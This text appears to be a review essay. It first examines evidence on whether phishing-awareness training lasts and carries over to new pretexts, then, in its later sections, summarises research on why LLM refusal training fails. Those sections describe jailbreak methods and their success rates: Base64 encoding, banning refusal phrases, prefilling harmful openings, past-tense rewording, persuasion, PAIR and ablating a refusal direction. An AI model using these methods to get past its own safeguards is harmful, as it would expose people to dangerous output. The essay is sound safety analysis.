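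The spacing of sessions may also matter. Luo's *Phish me once, shame on you; phish me twice, shame on me* compared three schedules for embedded training in an eight-month field experiment with more than 8,000 employees. People retained most when the gaps between sessions grew longer. Comparing the schedules with each other can't show how much better any of them is than no training.

### The flat line at UC San Diego

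If training makes employees less likely to click phishing links but the effect fades over months, those who have just finished a course should click less than those who took it long ago. Ho and colleagues could check this at UC San Diego Health because employees there take the annual course at different times of year. In any month of the trial, some had finished it within the past few weeks and others almost a year earlier, while about 16% were overdue.

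The odds of failing a phishing simulation barely changed with time since the course. Each additional 30 days multiplied the odds by 0.998 (95% interval 0.996 to 1.000, p = 0.06), after adjustment for the message, the month, the order of messages and the employee's earlier failures. Over a year, that compounds to odds about 2% lower, which is a drop of a quarter of a percentage point at a failure rate of 12%. Forgetting would raise the failure rate, and the interval almost rules out a steady rise.

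However, a flat line could mean either that the training has a lasting effect or that it has none. If a course permanently cut a hospital's click rate from 20% to 12%, a graph of clicks against days since training would be flat at 12%. The graph would look the same if the course did nothing and staff had always clicked 12% of the time. Researchers would need an untrained group to tell these cases apart, and this analysis had none because Ho and colleagues left out anyone who had never been due to take the course. They read the flat line as evidence against a benefit because earlier studies had led them to expect any benefit to fade.

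A benefit that lasts only a few days might also not show up in the line, because the graphs group employees into 30-day bands. New employees take the course within weeks of joining, so they are probably more common among the recently trained. At the companies Tóth and colleagues studied, newcomers accounted for a disproportionate share of successful attacks. The San Diego analysis did not adjust for length of service, so extra clicks by newcomers could have masked a small, short-lived benefit.

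Forgetting is a poor explanation for the annual course's weak results in the San Diego trial, because staff who had finished the course within the past month did no better than those who were overdue. Proofpoint, whose platform delivered the trial's embedded lessons, does blame forgetting, and says it is unsurprising that annual training lowered click rates by only 1.7%. But that figure is the effect of the embedded lessons, not the annual course.

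### Is there anything to wear off?

The other evidence favours the explanation that annual training had little effect on clicking to begin with. A large, permanent benefit seems unlikely, because people in the German study lost about half their new skill in four months, even though they were told to look for phishing during the test. Repeating the course every year might make the skill more stable, but nobody has shown that it does. At the American financial technology firm, trained employees clicked about as often as untrained ones within three months of compulsory training. The control group was small, so the trial can't rule out a modest early benefit, but it showed no sign of a large one that later faded.

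Longer-term evidence on embedded training is consistent with this. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed data on 19,341 faculty and staff from 17 simulated phishing campaigns that a large research university ran between June 2016 and February 2020. Anyone who clicked saw a lesson. People who had clicked on one message clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for people who had not. Some of this gap, and possibly most, reflects lasting differences in how careful people are. After adjusting for those differences and for each person's history, the researchers estimate that a click and its lesson together raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points.

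A lesson that protected people for several months should have lowered that chance. But the study doesn't show that the lessons themselves did harm, because everyone who clicked also saw a lesson, so the effects of the two can't be separated. The campaigns were also nearly three months apart on average, so the study could have missed a benefit that lasted only a few weeks. The content of the lesson seems to have mattered too, since the increase largely disappeared when the page explained how phishing exploits emotions and mental shortcuts, or urged people to report suspicious messages.

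Tóth and colleagues found that failures fell over a full year, but simulations and retraining continued every month, so the study couldn't measure forgetting after training stopped. The best evidence that training can change behaviour for months comes from the student experiments published in *MIS Quarterly*. Those students were probably newer to such training than the staff in San Diego, so a first course may have a lasting effect on clicking even if later courses add no benefit that could wear off.

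## Does training on one pretext protect against another?

Anti-phishing training carries over to new pretexts, but the protection is small and varies from one message to the next. At UC San Diego Health, 3.4% of untrained employees and about 1.1% of trained ones fell for a message saying that hackers had stolen their password. About 31% of both groups fell for a message about a new holiday and sick-leave policy.

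The table lists all ten messages from the trial by Ho and colleagues. The "trained" column averages the four lesson formats, and the differences come from unrounded figures.

| What the message said | Control | Trained | Points fewer among trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the new building evacuation plan | 11.7% | 8.6% | 3.0 |
| Read the new dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% | 2.9 |
| Someone has shared a document | 9.6% | 6.8% | 2.8 |
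| Your password has been stolen | 3.4% | 1.1% | 2.3 |
| Enrolment for benefits is about to open | 9.0% | 6.8% | 2.2 |
| Pay your speeding fine | 20.4% | 18.3% | 2.1 |
| Review a document for signature | 11.1% | 10.0% | 1.1 |
| A doctor has shared a file | 9.9% | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Holiday and sick leave have changed | 31.0% | 30.8% | 0.3 |
| Your account has been suspended | 1.6% | 1.9% | −0.3 |

The type of story doesn't predict how much training helps. The stolen-password and suspended-account messages were almost the same. Both claimed to come from IT staff and asked the recipient to click a link to reset something. Trained employees clicked the link in the stolen-password message only a third as often as untrained employees did, but they clicked the one in the suspended-account message slightly more often. Results also differed between the two messages about staff benefits.

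Chance explains some of this, because only about 1,000 people in the control group received the suspended-account message and about 16 of them clicked, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. For the holiday message, a rough 95% interval for the effect of training runs from 1.4 percentage points more clicks to 2.0 points fewer, which includes the average benefit of 1.7 points.

The gap on the stolen-password message is too large to be explained by chance, but training may not account for all of it. In each of two months, a faulty setting quarantined the messages meant for one part of the control group, and Ho and colleagues excluded those results. The control and trained averages for a message may therefore cover slightly different months, and these raw figures, unlike the main analysis, aren't adjusted for that.

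If the differences are real, what the lessons taught may explain some of them. Staff learned to look for spelling mistakes, an odd tone, impersonal greetings, and threats or urgent demands. The stolen-password message threatened to cut off the recipient's access. The holiday message only announced a new policy, so a tip about threats would not have helped anyone spot it. But the suspended-account message also pressured the reader, and training made no visible difference against it.

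### What the overall effect measures

Nearly every message in the trial was new to its recipient. Only one of the four tracks repeated a message, and leaving out the repeat did not change the results. The small overall benefit therefore measures transfer, because employees who learned from one message always faced a different one next. Some of this transfer is between similar messages, since three of the ten involved shared documents and an employee caught by one could later receive another.

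However, the trial can't show what proportion of the training effect carried over, because the published results don't separate out the one message that staff saw twice. Without that result, it's unclear how much better people became at resisting the message they had trained on. They may have learned little from the lesson, which a wider variety of examples would not fix, or they may have learned it but failed to apply it to new messages. The first explanation is more likely because most staff spent little time on the lesson.

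Early laboratory work was more encouraging. People who received a lesson after falling for a phishing email could apply some of it to other types of phishing, and did so better than people who were sent the same material in an ordinary email.

### Falling for the same cues again

To study transfer more closely, researchers need a measure of how alike two messages are. Hydari and colleagues used one in their analysis of the university's phishing campaigns. They recorded which of five persuasive cues each message contained: authority, urgency, money, curiosity, and references to the university's internal affairs. They then compared messages with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of cues that two messages share by the number that appear in at least one of them:

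J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For example, a tax notice used authority, urgency and money, while an email-account alert used authority, urgency and internal affairs. They share two of the four cues used between them, so their similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. The index doesn't take the story into account, so a message about a meeting and a notice about rejected emails score 1 because both used the same four cues.

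After people clicked on a message and received the lesson, they were 4.1 percentage points more likely to click on the next message if the two shared no cues, 7.0 points more likely at the average similarity of 0.475, and 11.1 points more likely if the cues were identical. They were also 1.8 points more likely to report the next message if the two shared no cues, but there was almost no effect on reporting when the messages were very similar.

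This is the reverse of what a successful lesson should do, which is help most with messages like the one that prompted it. But there were no untrained clickers for comparison, so the results don't directly test whether protection transfers. They show that people remain vulnerable to similar cues. Someone who pays invoices all day may always be easy to catch with a message about money, and a lesson could reduce that weakness without removing it. The statistical adjustments account for people who click more on everything, but not fully for people with a lasting weakness for one kind of message.

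### Habit or character?

The size of the overall increase depends on how the analysis adjusts for lasting differences between people. Before adjusting for them, Hydari and colleagues estimated that a click raised the chance of clicking next time by 11.6 percentage points. They then tried two ways of adjusting for these differences.

The first method gives extra weight to people whose behaviour was surprising given their history, which makes clickers and non-clickers more comparable. It lowered the estimate to 9.8 points. The second models each person's lasting tendency to click, partly from how they responded to the first message they received, and lowered the estimate to 1.4 points. A method combining the two gave 7.1 points, but it captures lasting tendencies less completely than the second does. The researchers therefore treat 1.4 points as a lower bound and 7.1 as an upper bound.

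They also conclude that roughly 85 to 90% of the apparent persistence comes from stable differences between people. This estimate uses the lower bound, where the drop from 9.8 to 1.4 is 86% and the drop from 11.6 to 1.4 is 88%. The same calculation with the upper bound gives only 28% and 39%, so stable differences could explain anywhere from about a third of repeat clicking to nearly all of it. The figures for similar and dissimilar messages come from the upper-bound method, so they are probably too high, although the upward trend may still be real.

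The design of the lesson page seemed to make a large difference. A click raised the chance of clicking next time by 6.2 points when the page that followed had none of the features the researchers recorded. The increase was 1.3 points when the page used emotional warnings or simple rules of thumb. Most of these pages also explained how the message had manipulated the reader. When the page also urged people to report suspicious messages, the increase was 0.1 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Pages that marked the warning signs in the phishing email itself did slightly worse than pages that did not.

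The university didn't assign these pages at random, so the comparison doesn't establish that explaining manipulation in general works better than pointing out the flaws in one email. It used the emotional warnings and rules of thumb only from November 2018 onwards, and only with messages that aroused curiosity. Clicks on curiosity messages led to less repeat clicking than clicks on other messages, so part of the benefit could come from the type of message or from something else that changed at the university in those years.

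### How memory could limit transfer

One explanation for the importance of similarity is that people judge a new email by remembering earlier ones. Cranford, Singh and colleagues, in *Modeling Phishing Susceptibility as Decisions from Experience*, built a computer model of this process. Its memory holds past emails, each labelled as phishing or genuine. When a new email arrives, the model combines the labels of past emails, giving most weight to those with the highest activation, meaning those that come to mind most easily. The activation of a remembered email i is

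Aᵢ = ln Σⱼ tⱼ^(−d) + MP × Σₖ Sim(vₖ, cₖ) + εᵢ

The first term raises the activation with each encounter with the example and lowers it as time passes, to represent practice and forgetting. In this term, tⱼ is the time since the person's jth encounter, and d is the rate of decay. The second term compares five parts of the old and new emails: the sender's address, subject line, body, link text and the address behind the link. Each comparison gives a score between 0 and 1 for how close the two texts are in meaning, and MP sets how much similarity counts. The last term, εᵢ, is random noise.

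Suppose an employee has learned that one message was phishing, and now receives another phishing message that also resembles a genuine email they remember. The table uses an activation of 4.0 for the memory of the genuine email, the researchers' value of 2 for MP, and the standard decay rate of 0.5, with time in days. It leaves out noise. The last column gives the phishing example's share of the total weight when these are the only two memories included.

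| Age of the phishing example | Similarity to the new message (out of 5) | Activation | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3 | 0 + 6 = 6.0 | 99.7% |
| 30 days | 3 | −1.7 + 6 = 4.3 | 70% |
| 1 day | 2 | 0 + 4 = 4.0 | 50% |
| 30 days | 2 | −1.7 + 4 = 2.3 | 0.8% |

A month's delay or a less familiar message weakens the example's influence but still leaves a good deal of it. Together they leave almost none. Repetition helps offset the delay, since four encounters a month ago give a first term of about −0.3, close to the 0 for a single encounter yesterday.

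The equation combines forgetting and transfer, but the phishing data support only part of it. Cranford and colleagues set d to 0 when they fitted the model to people's decisions. Each t^(−d) then equals 1, so the first term depends only on the number of encounters, and memories do not fade. With the standard value of 0.5, the model gave too much weight to recent emails and classified too many messages as genuine. The researchers argue that participants' memories from years of using email had already settled to a steady level. This is reasonable for a single laboratory session, but the experiment provides no evidence about how lessons fade over months.

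In the experiment, 298 people judged ten emails, then 40 practice emails with feedback after each, then another ten. Depending on the group, 10, 20 or 30 of the practice emails were phishing. People who saw more phishing in practice caught more of it afterwards, but they also raised more false alarms, and the model reproduced both effects. In the model, each additional phishing example makes "phishing" a slightly more likely answer to any email. Practice on many phishing examples may therefore carry over to new messages partly by making people more suspicious of all email.

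The model compares the meaning of texts and cannot learn a rule, such as how to read a web address. That kind of knowledge lasted best in the student study by Berens and colleagues. Memory for examples may explain how most people deal with email most of the time without limiting what training could teach them.

In *Privileged Learning for Instance Representation in Cognitive Models of Phishing Decisions*, Mehrabi and Rajivan (2026) tested a newer model of the same type by giving each of 84 simulated people the email history of one real participant. The model described emails by features that readers had noticed, such as a request for action or a deadline. It predicted responses with 73% accuracy for new emails from the same experiment, but only 62% for emails from a different one. This drop measures how well the model transfers and is not direct evidence of how well people do. The researchers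 suggest that their list of features was too narrow and left out influences such as who the sender was.

### Does a general habit carry over better?

A list of warning signs can help only with messages that contain them, whereas a habit of pausing over any unexpected request should apply to every pretext, including ones nobody has thought of yet. *Training to Mitigate Phishing Attacks Using Mindfulness Techniques* (Jensen, Dinger and colleagues, 2017) compared the two approaches among 355 students, faculty and staff at an American university who already received regular guidance on phishing.

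Rule-based training taught participants to look for particular cues and follow set rules. Mindfulness training taught them to give more attention to messages that needed it, consider the context, and hold off judging anything suspicious. Robinson, in *Reducing Employee Phishing Risk with Mindfulness Training*, describes the mindfulness method as "stop, think, and check", where checking means confirming, usually by phone, that a request is genuine before acting on it. Ten days after the training, the researchers sent participants simulated phishing messages, some generic and some customised.

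People with mindfulness training resisted the messages better than those with rule-based training. According to Robinson, about 24% of untrained participants fell for the attack, compared with 11.8% after rule-based training and 7.5% after mindfulness training. By these figures, the mindfulness rate is 36% lower than the rule-based rate. The University of Virginia's *How Mindfulness Can Help Prevent Hacks and Four More Cybersecurity Tips* puts the advantage at 38%.

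These percentages are based on few people. If the groups were of similar size, the difference between the two kinds of training comes from only about half a dozen participants. The benefit was clearest among people who were confident they could spot phishing, who paid little attention to their email, or who saw little risk online. That makes sense if the training works by interrupting automatic responses. It also fits the interviews by Lain and colleagues, in which people who knew the standard advice had clicked anyway.

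*Learning not to take the bait* (Nguyen, Jensen and Day, 2023) tested whether the advantage of mindfulness training lasts. Participants received rule-based training, mindfulness training or neither. They were sent simulated phishing messages one and eight weeks later, and they sorted emails immediately after the training and again at ten weeks. After two months, people with mindfulness training fell for fewer simulated attacks than those with rule-based training. They were also better at telling phishing from genuine email (a higher d′), although the two groups were about equally cautious.

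The same experiment also tested overlearning, or continuing to practise after mastering the material. Overlearning made people less likely to fall for simulated attacks, but it also made them more cautious, so some of the benefit may have come from that caution.

The finding about caution is less certain than it looks. *Learning Not to Take the Bait*, Nguyen's thesis about what appears to be the same experiment, reports that the 453 students became more cautious after mindfulness training than after rule-based training. But the advantage that mindfulness training gave them in telling the two kinds of email apart faded at a similar rate to the skill from rule-based training. Mindfulness training seems to give people more skill at first, but the thesis gives no reason to think that its effects last unusually long.

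These results make mindfulness training the most promising protection against new pretexts, but they don't show that it transfers better, because it may work better on every kind of message. To find out, researchers would have to test both kinds of training on messages that resemble the training examples and on messages that don't, then compare how much each group's performance drops. A trial among employees would also be useful, because rule-based training halved the number of victims in this university study but has done far less in large organisations.

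### Inoculation against new arguments

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in persuasion since the early 1960s. In psychological inoculation, a method associated with William McGuire, people learn that someone may try to change their minds, then read a weakened argument and a rebuttal. This is meant to prepare them for stronger arguments later, as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease.

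Some of this research tested transfer directly. In 1961, Demetrios Papageorgis and McGuire gave people rebuttals of some arguments against widely held beliefs, then exposed them to different arguments against the same beliefs. The rebuttals still offered protection. In a 2010 meta-analysis of many later experiments, John Banas and Stephen Rains found no significant difference between protection against arguments people had seen rebutted and protection against new ones.

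This is better evidence of transfer than anything in the phishing trials, but the task was different. Participants were defending an opinion they already held, and the new arguments were against that same opinion. An employee facing a new pretext has no opinion to defend and may not realise that anyone is trying to persuade them.

More recent versions are closer to phishing training because they teach people to recognise manipulation techniques, such as stirring up fear or impersonating experts. In the online game *Bad News*, for example, players practise these techniques by running a fake news outlet. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues reported in 2021 that the game's benefit lasted at least three months when they tested players regularly, but faded within two months when they did not. Repeated testing seems to have acted as a reminder.

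Researchers disagree about whether such games improve judgement or only make people more suspicious. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed earlier experiments using signal detection methods. They found that the games made players more likely to call news false, whether or not it was, but no better at telling true news from false. However, a 2025 meta-analysis by Almog Simchon and colleagues found that inoculation made people better at telling the two apart without making them generally more suspicious. It covers more experiments and more kinds of inoculation, so it deserves more weight.

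### From email to other channels

Attackers can also switch to another channel, such as phone calls, text messages or printed QR codes. The phishing trials described so far tested email, so they don't show whether the training protects people on other channels.

One experiment did include text messages. In *Employee risk recognition and reporting of malicious elicitations*, Caputo, Danley and Ratcliff studied attempts to draw out sensitive information through what looks like ordinary professional conversation. They randomly assigned 72 employees of MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, half to read training slides and half to practise in their normal work for five weeks and receive feedback. Over the next 12 months, they sent both groups malicious and harmless messages by email and text. Employees who had practised reported more of the malicious ones, and the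 advantage lasted for up to a year.

The test messages differed from the practice messages, so the result suggests that practice with feedback can carry over to new examples of familiar techniques. It doesn't show transfer between channels, because the researchers didn't train people on email alone and then test them by text. The participants were also volunteers, and recruitment focused on people who networked actively or had public-facing roles.

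Whether training carries over to a new channel probably depends on what it taught. Hovering over a link to see its address is useless during a phone call, and a printed QR code doesn't show where it leads until someone scans it. Confirming an unexpected request through a separate, trusted contact would work in every channel. Participants in the mindfulness experiments learned that kind of check but were tested only by email.

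## What does a model learn when it is trained to refuse?

Training on plain harmful requests and short refusals teaches a model to turn down requests that look like the ones it has seen. It does much less to make the model use its wider knowledge of harm when someone disguises the request. Researchers disagree about why, and their explanations lead to different predictions about how models will respond to the next style of attack.

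### Narrow coverage and competing goals

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations for why safety training fails, which later researchers still use. In one, which they called mismatched generalisation, a model first learns from an enormous range of text and then gets safety training that covers a much narrower range, so it can have abilities that the safety training didn't cover. GPT-4, for example, could read and write Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text. It complied with 34% of 32 harmful requests in an attack that used this encoding, compared with 3% of the same requests in plain English. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3% of the encoded requests, mostly because it couldn't understand them, so GPT-4's greater ability made it easier to attack this way.

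The other explanation is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can set these goals against each other. One attack added harmless-looking instructions that prohibited the usual phrases of a refusal, and GPT-4 complied with 25% of the requests. When the researchers reversed those instructions, it complied with none, so the content of the instructions mattered, not just the extra text.

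Combining several simple attacks raised GPT-4's compliance to 94%. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, probably because Anthropic had trained it against them, but at least one of the other attacks worked on each of the 32 requests. Claude also refused a harmless request presented as role play, which suggests it had learned to refuse based on a request's style more than its harm.

Wei and colleagues could not inspect the companies' training data, so their evidence for both explanations is indirect. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) addresses mismatched generalisation and hypothesises that attacks a model can resist individually may succeed when combined.

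### The first few words of an answer

A model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and each token depends on those before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes the first few. If x is a harmful request and h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on are the tokens of a harmful answer, the probability of that answer is

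P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Training can bring the probability of an entire answer close to zero by making its first token unlikely, even if the rest of the answer remains as likely as before once that token is in place.

To show how much the opening of an answer affects the rest, the researchers tested a version of Llama 2 with no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 69% of 330 harmful requests, but to only 2% when they started its answer with an apology and the beginning of a refusal. When they gave the safety-trained version the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57%.

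Ordinary training examples give a model little practice at refusing after it has started a harmful answer, because people don't normally write answers that begin to help with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that almost always opens with a refusal gets almost no feedback on what to do after a harmful opening.

Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and becomes a refusal, and included ordinary requests to keep the model useful. The rate of harmful continuations fell to 3% when five tokens were supplied and 5% when 40 were supplied. The success rate of an attack that automatically searches for text to add to a request also fell, from 37% to 18%, although the new examples contained no such text. Shallow refusals therefore seem to be part of why that attack works. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current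 models as shallow in this sense, citing the 2024 work.

This account explains why a model continues a harmful answer after starting one. It explains less well why an attack such as rewording a request in the past tense works, since there the model generates the first word of the answer itself and still complies. The failure must happen before that word, in how the model processes the request.

### A direction for refusal

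As a model reads a request, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which its layers repeatedly update. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared the activations for harmful and harmless requests by subtracting one average from the other:

r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

The result, r, is a direction in the space of possible activations. The researchers tested it in 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Removing the part of the activations that lay along r largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, with little effect on most tests of general ability. Adding r made them refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports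 that directions found in the same way also behaved as expected in the newer Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

These experiments show that the direction affects refusal, but they don't show what it represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of a decision to refuse. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises later work by Zhao and others that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. If the two are separate, a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has stopped it from refusing.

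There is also more than one refusal direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated 11 in each of three models in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, covering requests that were dangerous, too vague or beyond the model's abilities. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. In Gemma 2, removing any one of them reversed at most 14% of refusals, while removing a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 reversed 81%. This suggests that the different kinds of refusal have a common core.

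Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect, making the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. In signal detection terms, this mostly lowers C without improving d′. So a direction that controls whether a model refuses isn't necessarily where the model works out what is harmful.

### Do different jailbreaks work in the same way?

If all jailbreaks interfere with the same internal process, a defence built against known styles might also stop new ones. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) found some evidence for this in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. For each type of jailbreak, they measured the average change in a model's activations relative to the plain request. They then subtracted that change while the model answered jailbreaks that had previously succeeded.

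In Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, a correction to the activations derived from one jailbreak cut the jailbreak success rate from 100% to an average of 2%, including for jailbreaks unlike that one. A random change of the same size cut it only to 66%. Successful jailbreaks also made the activations at the end of a request line up less with the direction for harmfulness, in effect lowering the model's estimate of how harmful the request was.

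That can't be the whole mechanism, because the jailbreaks that lowered the reading most were not the most successful, and the reading fell much less in another model, MPT 7B. When the researchers removed the harmfulness component from their corrections, jailbreaks succeeded 48% of the time instead of 2% in Vicuna 13B, but the rate barely changed in MPT 7B. The researchers also left out encoded requests, which are the clearest examples of mismatched generalisation.

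Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 methods and trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's activations whether an attempt would succeed. The probes were right at least 70% of the time on new attempts using familiar methods. On methods left out of their training, their average accuracy ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and type of probe, compared with 50% for guessing.

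Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to alter activations as the models answered plain harmful requests. Nonlinear probes, which can detect combinations of features that no single direction captures, raised average compliance from 21% to 41% or lowered it to 5%. Linear probes raised it only to 28% or lowered it only to 15%. They conclude that different attacks exploit different, nonlinear features, though they acknowledge that their probes may have missed features that all the attacks share.

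Both results could be interpreted differently. Subtracting the effect of a jailbreak may make a model more likely to refuse in general, which would block other jailbreaks even if they worked differently. The probes could have learned to recognise which method an attacker was using. Because methods differed greatly in how often they succeeded, this would help with familiar methods but be useless for a new one. The two sets of results are consistent if jailbreaks work in different ways but share a final step, in which the model fails to refuse. A defence at that step could cover many styles, while a detector trained on the steps before it would keep missing new methods.

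### Knowledge that direct refusals leave unused

A model might comply with a disguised request because it lacks the knowledge needed to identify the harm, or because it has that knowledge but doesn't use it. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these two causes in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*. They trained two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 5,000 harmful requests paired with direct refusals and 30,000 ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. They tested the models on plain harmful requests and on four styles of jailbreak that were not in the training data.

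The table gives attack success rates. "Best of 64" means the researchers sampled 64 answers and counted the safest. The "reasoning" columns show models they trained with their proposed remedy.

| Attack | 8B, direct refusals | 8B, direct refusals, best of 64 | 8B, reasoning | 70B, direct refusals | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 3.5% | 1.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
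| Jailbreaks shared online | 45.5% | 5% | 4% | 70% | 4% |
| Pretending to use a cipher | 58% | 16.5% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Past tense | 50% | 20% | 17% | 40% | 19% |
| Persuasion | 92% | 32% | 44% | 72% | 38% |

Wang and colleagues take the best-of-64 results as a sign that the model has the knowledge to refuse but doesn't use it consistently. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because repeated sampling makes a model look safer. If the answers are independent, a model that complied 90% of the time would have a best-of-64 failure rate of about 0.1%. The test shows that a model can sometimes produce a safe answer, and an irrelevant answer would count as safe too.

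The researchers also trained models on a smaller set, with 800 harmful requests and 2,500 ordinary ones. Moving to the larger set lowered the 8B model's failure rate on past-tense requests from 66% to 50%, but the rate rose from 31.5% to 45.5% on jailbreaks shared online and from 84% to 92% on persuasion. The added helpful examples may have contributed to these increases, but training on additional direct refusals did not make the model more resistant in general.

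To explain this, the researchers borrow a result from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies how well learning in one setting carries over to another:

error on new attacks ≤ error on training cases + d + λ

The term d is the distance between the training cases and the new attacks as the model represents them, and λ is an error that remains regardless of training. Adding more examples of plain requests reduces the training error, which was already small, but may not reduce d. In plots of the 8B model's activations, plain harmful requests formed a group well apart from helpful ones, while disguised requests were mixed in with the helpful ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that direct refusals had taught the model a shortcut based on surface features. The plots reduce thousands of dimensions to a few, so they illustrate this explanation but don't prove it.

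### Training a model to reason before it refuses

The proposed remedy, Safety Reasoning with Guidelines, replaces direct refusals with worked examples. The researchers gave GPT-4o harmful requests along with guidelines to reason in steps, reflect on its progress, score the safety of its reasoning from 0 to 1, and base the final answer on that score. Other models checked the results, and the researchers kept only examples that followed the guidelines and ended in a refusal. They then removed the guidelines from the requests and trained the Llama models on the examples. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 similarly, with a written safety policy in place of the guidelines.

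Across the four unfamiliar styles, the average attack success rate fell from 61% to 16% for the 8B model and from 69% to 15% for the 70B model. Both versions were trained on the same harmful requests, so a wider range of attacks can't explain the improvement. But GPT-4o's reasoning may have taught the models something new as well as prompting them to use what they already knew.

Reasoning alone wasn't always enough. In a smaller experiment, models trained to reason without scoring themselves failed on 30% of jailbreaks shared online, nearly the same as the 31.5% for models trained to refuse directly. Adding reflection and a safety score lowered the failure rate to 11%, and requiring the answer to follow from the score lowered it to 4.5%. In one example, a model recognised the harm and gave its own reasoning a safety score of 0, but still produced the harmful answer.

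The remedy was also less effective against PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request. The attack's success rate fell from 96% to 68% for the 8B model and from 94% to 58% for the 70B model. Adding a guideline about invented roles and scenarios at test time lowered the rates to 14% and 4%. But the researchers wrote that guideline after examining PAIR's successes, so these lower rates don't measure resistance to an unseen attack.

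The gains are also large partly because the comparison was weak. Before Wang and colleagues applied their method to it, Meta's own safety-trained Llama 3 8B complied with only 2% of the jailbreaks shared online and none of the cipher attacks. The method lowered its failures from 21% to 6% on past-tense requests, but only from 32% to 26% on persuasion. Their models did slightly better on average at coding, mathematics and using tools, but those tests don't measure whether the models had become more likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

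### A flaw in how models represent requests?

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, argue that failure to generalise from safety training doesn't fully explain why jailbreaks transfer between models. They tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models to learn when a prompt that worked on one would work on another. To compare two models, they took 10,000 harmless requests and found the 100 nearest neighbours of each request in each model's activations. Their similarity score is the Jaccard index of the two sets of neighbour pairs, the same overlap measure that Hydari and colleagues used for phishing cues.

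The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. Models from the same family may share safety training as well as representations, so this correlation can't establish the cause.

Angell and colleagues dealt with part of that problem in a second experiment, where they trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests, without using any of its answers to harmful ones. In one pair of models, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs tested, jailbreaks that worked well on the imitator became more likely to work on the original. The researchers infer that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in representations that models share, and they recommend safeguards outside the model, such as separate classifiers that check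 its answers.

The evidence that representation matters is good, but it doesn't rule out mismatched generalisation. If two models represent a disguised request close to harmless ones, refusal training that covers only plain requests will leave the same gap in each, and the same jailbreak will work on both. The plots by Wang and colleagues show this arrangement. Their reasoning models also separated most of the attacks from helpful requests, so it seems better training could fix at least some of the flaw.

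### What to expect from a new style of attack

The explanations lead to different expectations about an attack that nobody has used before.

| Explanation | When the new attack should work | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched generalisation | The model understands the disguise, but its safety training included nothing similar | Broader training, or training that makes the model work out what a request is for |
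| Competing objectives | Refusing would conflict with instructions the model has learned to follow | Changing how training balances the goals, since extra examples leave the conflict in place |
| Shallow alignment | The attack gets the model past its usual opening refusal | Practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer |
| A shared internal mechanism | The attack lowers the model's reading of harm or blocks the step to refusal | One defence at that point, which should cover many styles |
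| Separate mechanisms | The attack uses features that earlier attacks did not | A new defence for each kind of attack |
| Shared flaws in representation | The attack already works on a model with similar representations | Better representations, or checks outside the model |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. For example, a disguise might make the model group a harmful request with harmless ones, and if refusal is shallow, the model then has no second chance to stop. Mismatched generalisation has the broadest support because it explains both why encoded requests work and why training on more direct refusals doesn't protect against unfamiliar styles. It can't explain why a model rates its own reasoning as unsafe and complies anyway, so broader training coverage alone is unlikely to be enough. A model trained only on direct refusals will probably be vulnerable to a new disguise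 that it can understand. A model trained to reason about requests should resist more disguises, though persuasion is the most likely of the tested styles to remain a problem.

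## How well do refusals hold against unseen styles of attack?

Refusals carry over well to plain harmful requests that a model has never seen, but much less well to requests in an unfamiliar form. In a 2024 test, seven of eight models complied with more than half of the harmful requests when these were reworded in the past tense, with up to 20 attempts per request. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resists far more attacks than its predecessors, including some by automated attackers that played no part in its training. But developers also add filters around their models, so a test of the finished product can miss a weakness in the model itself.

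### What carries over

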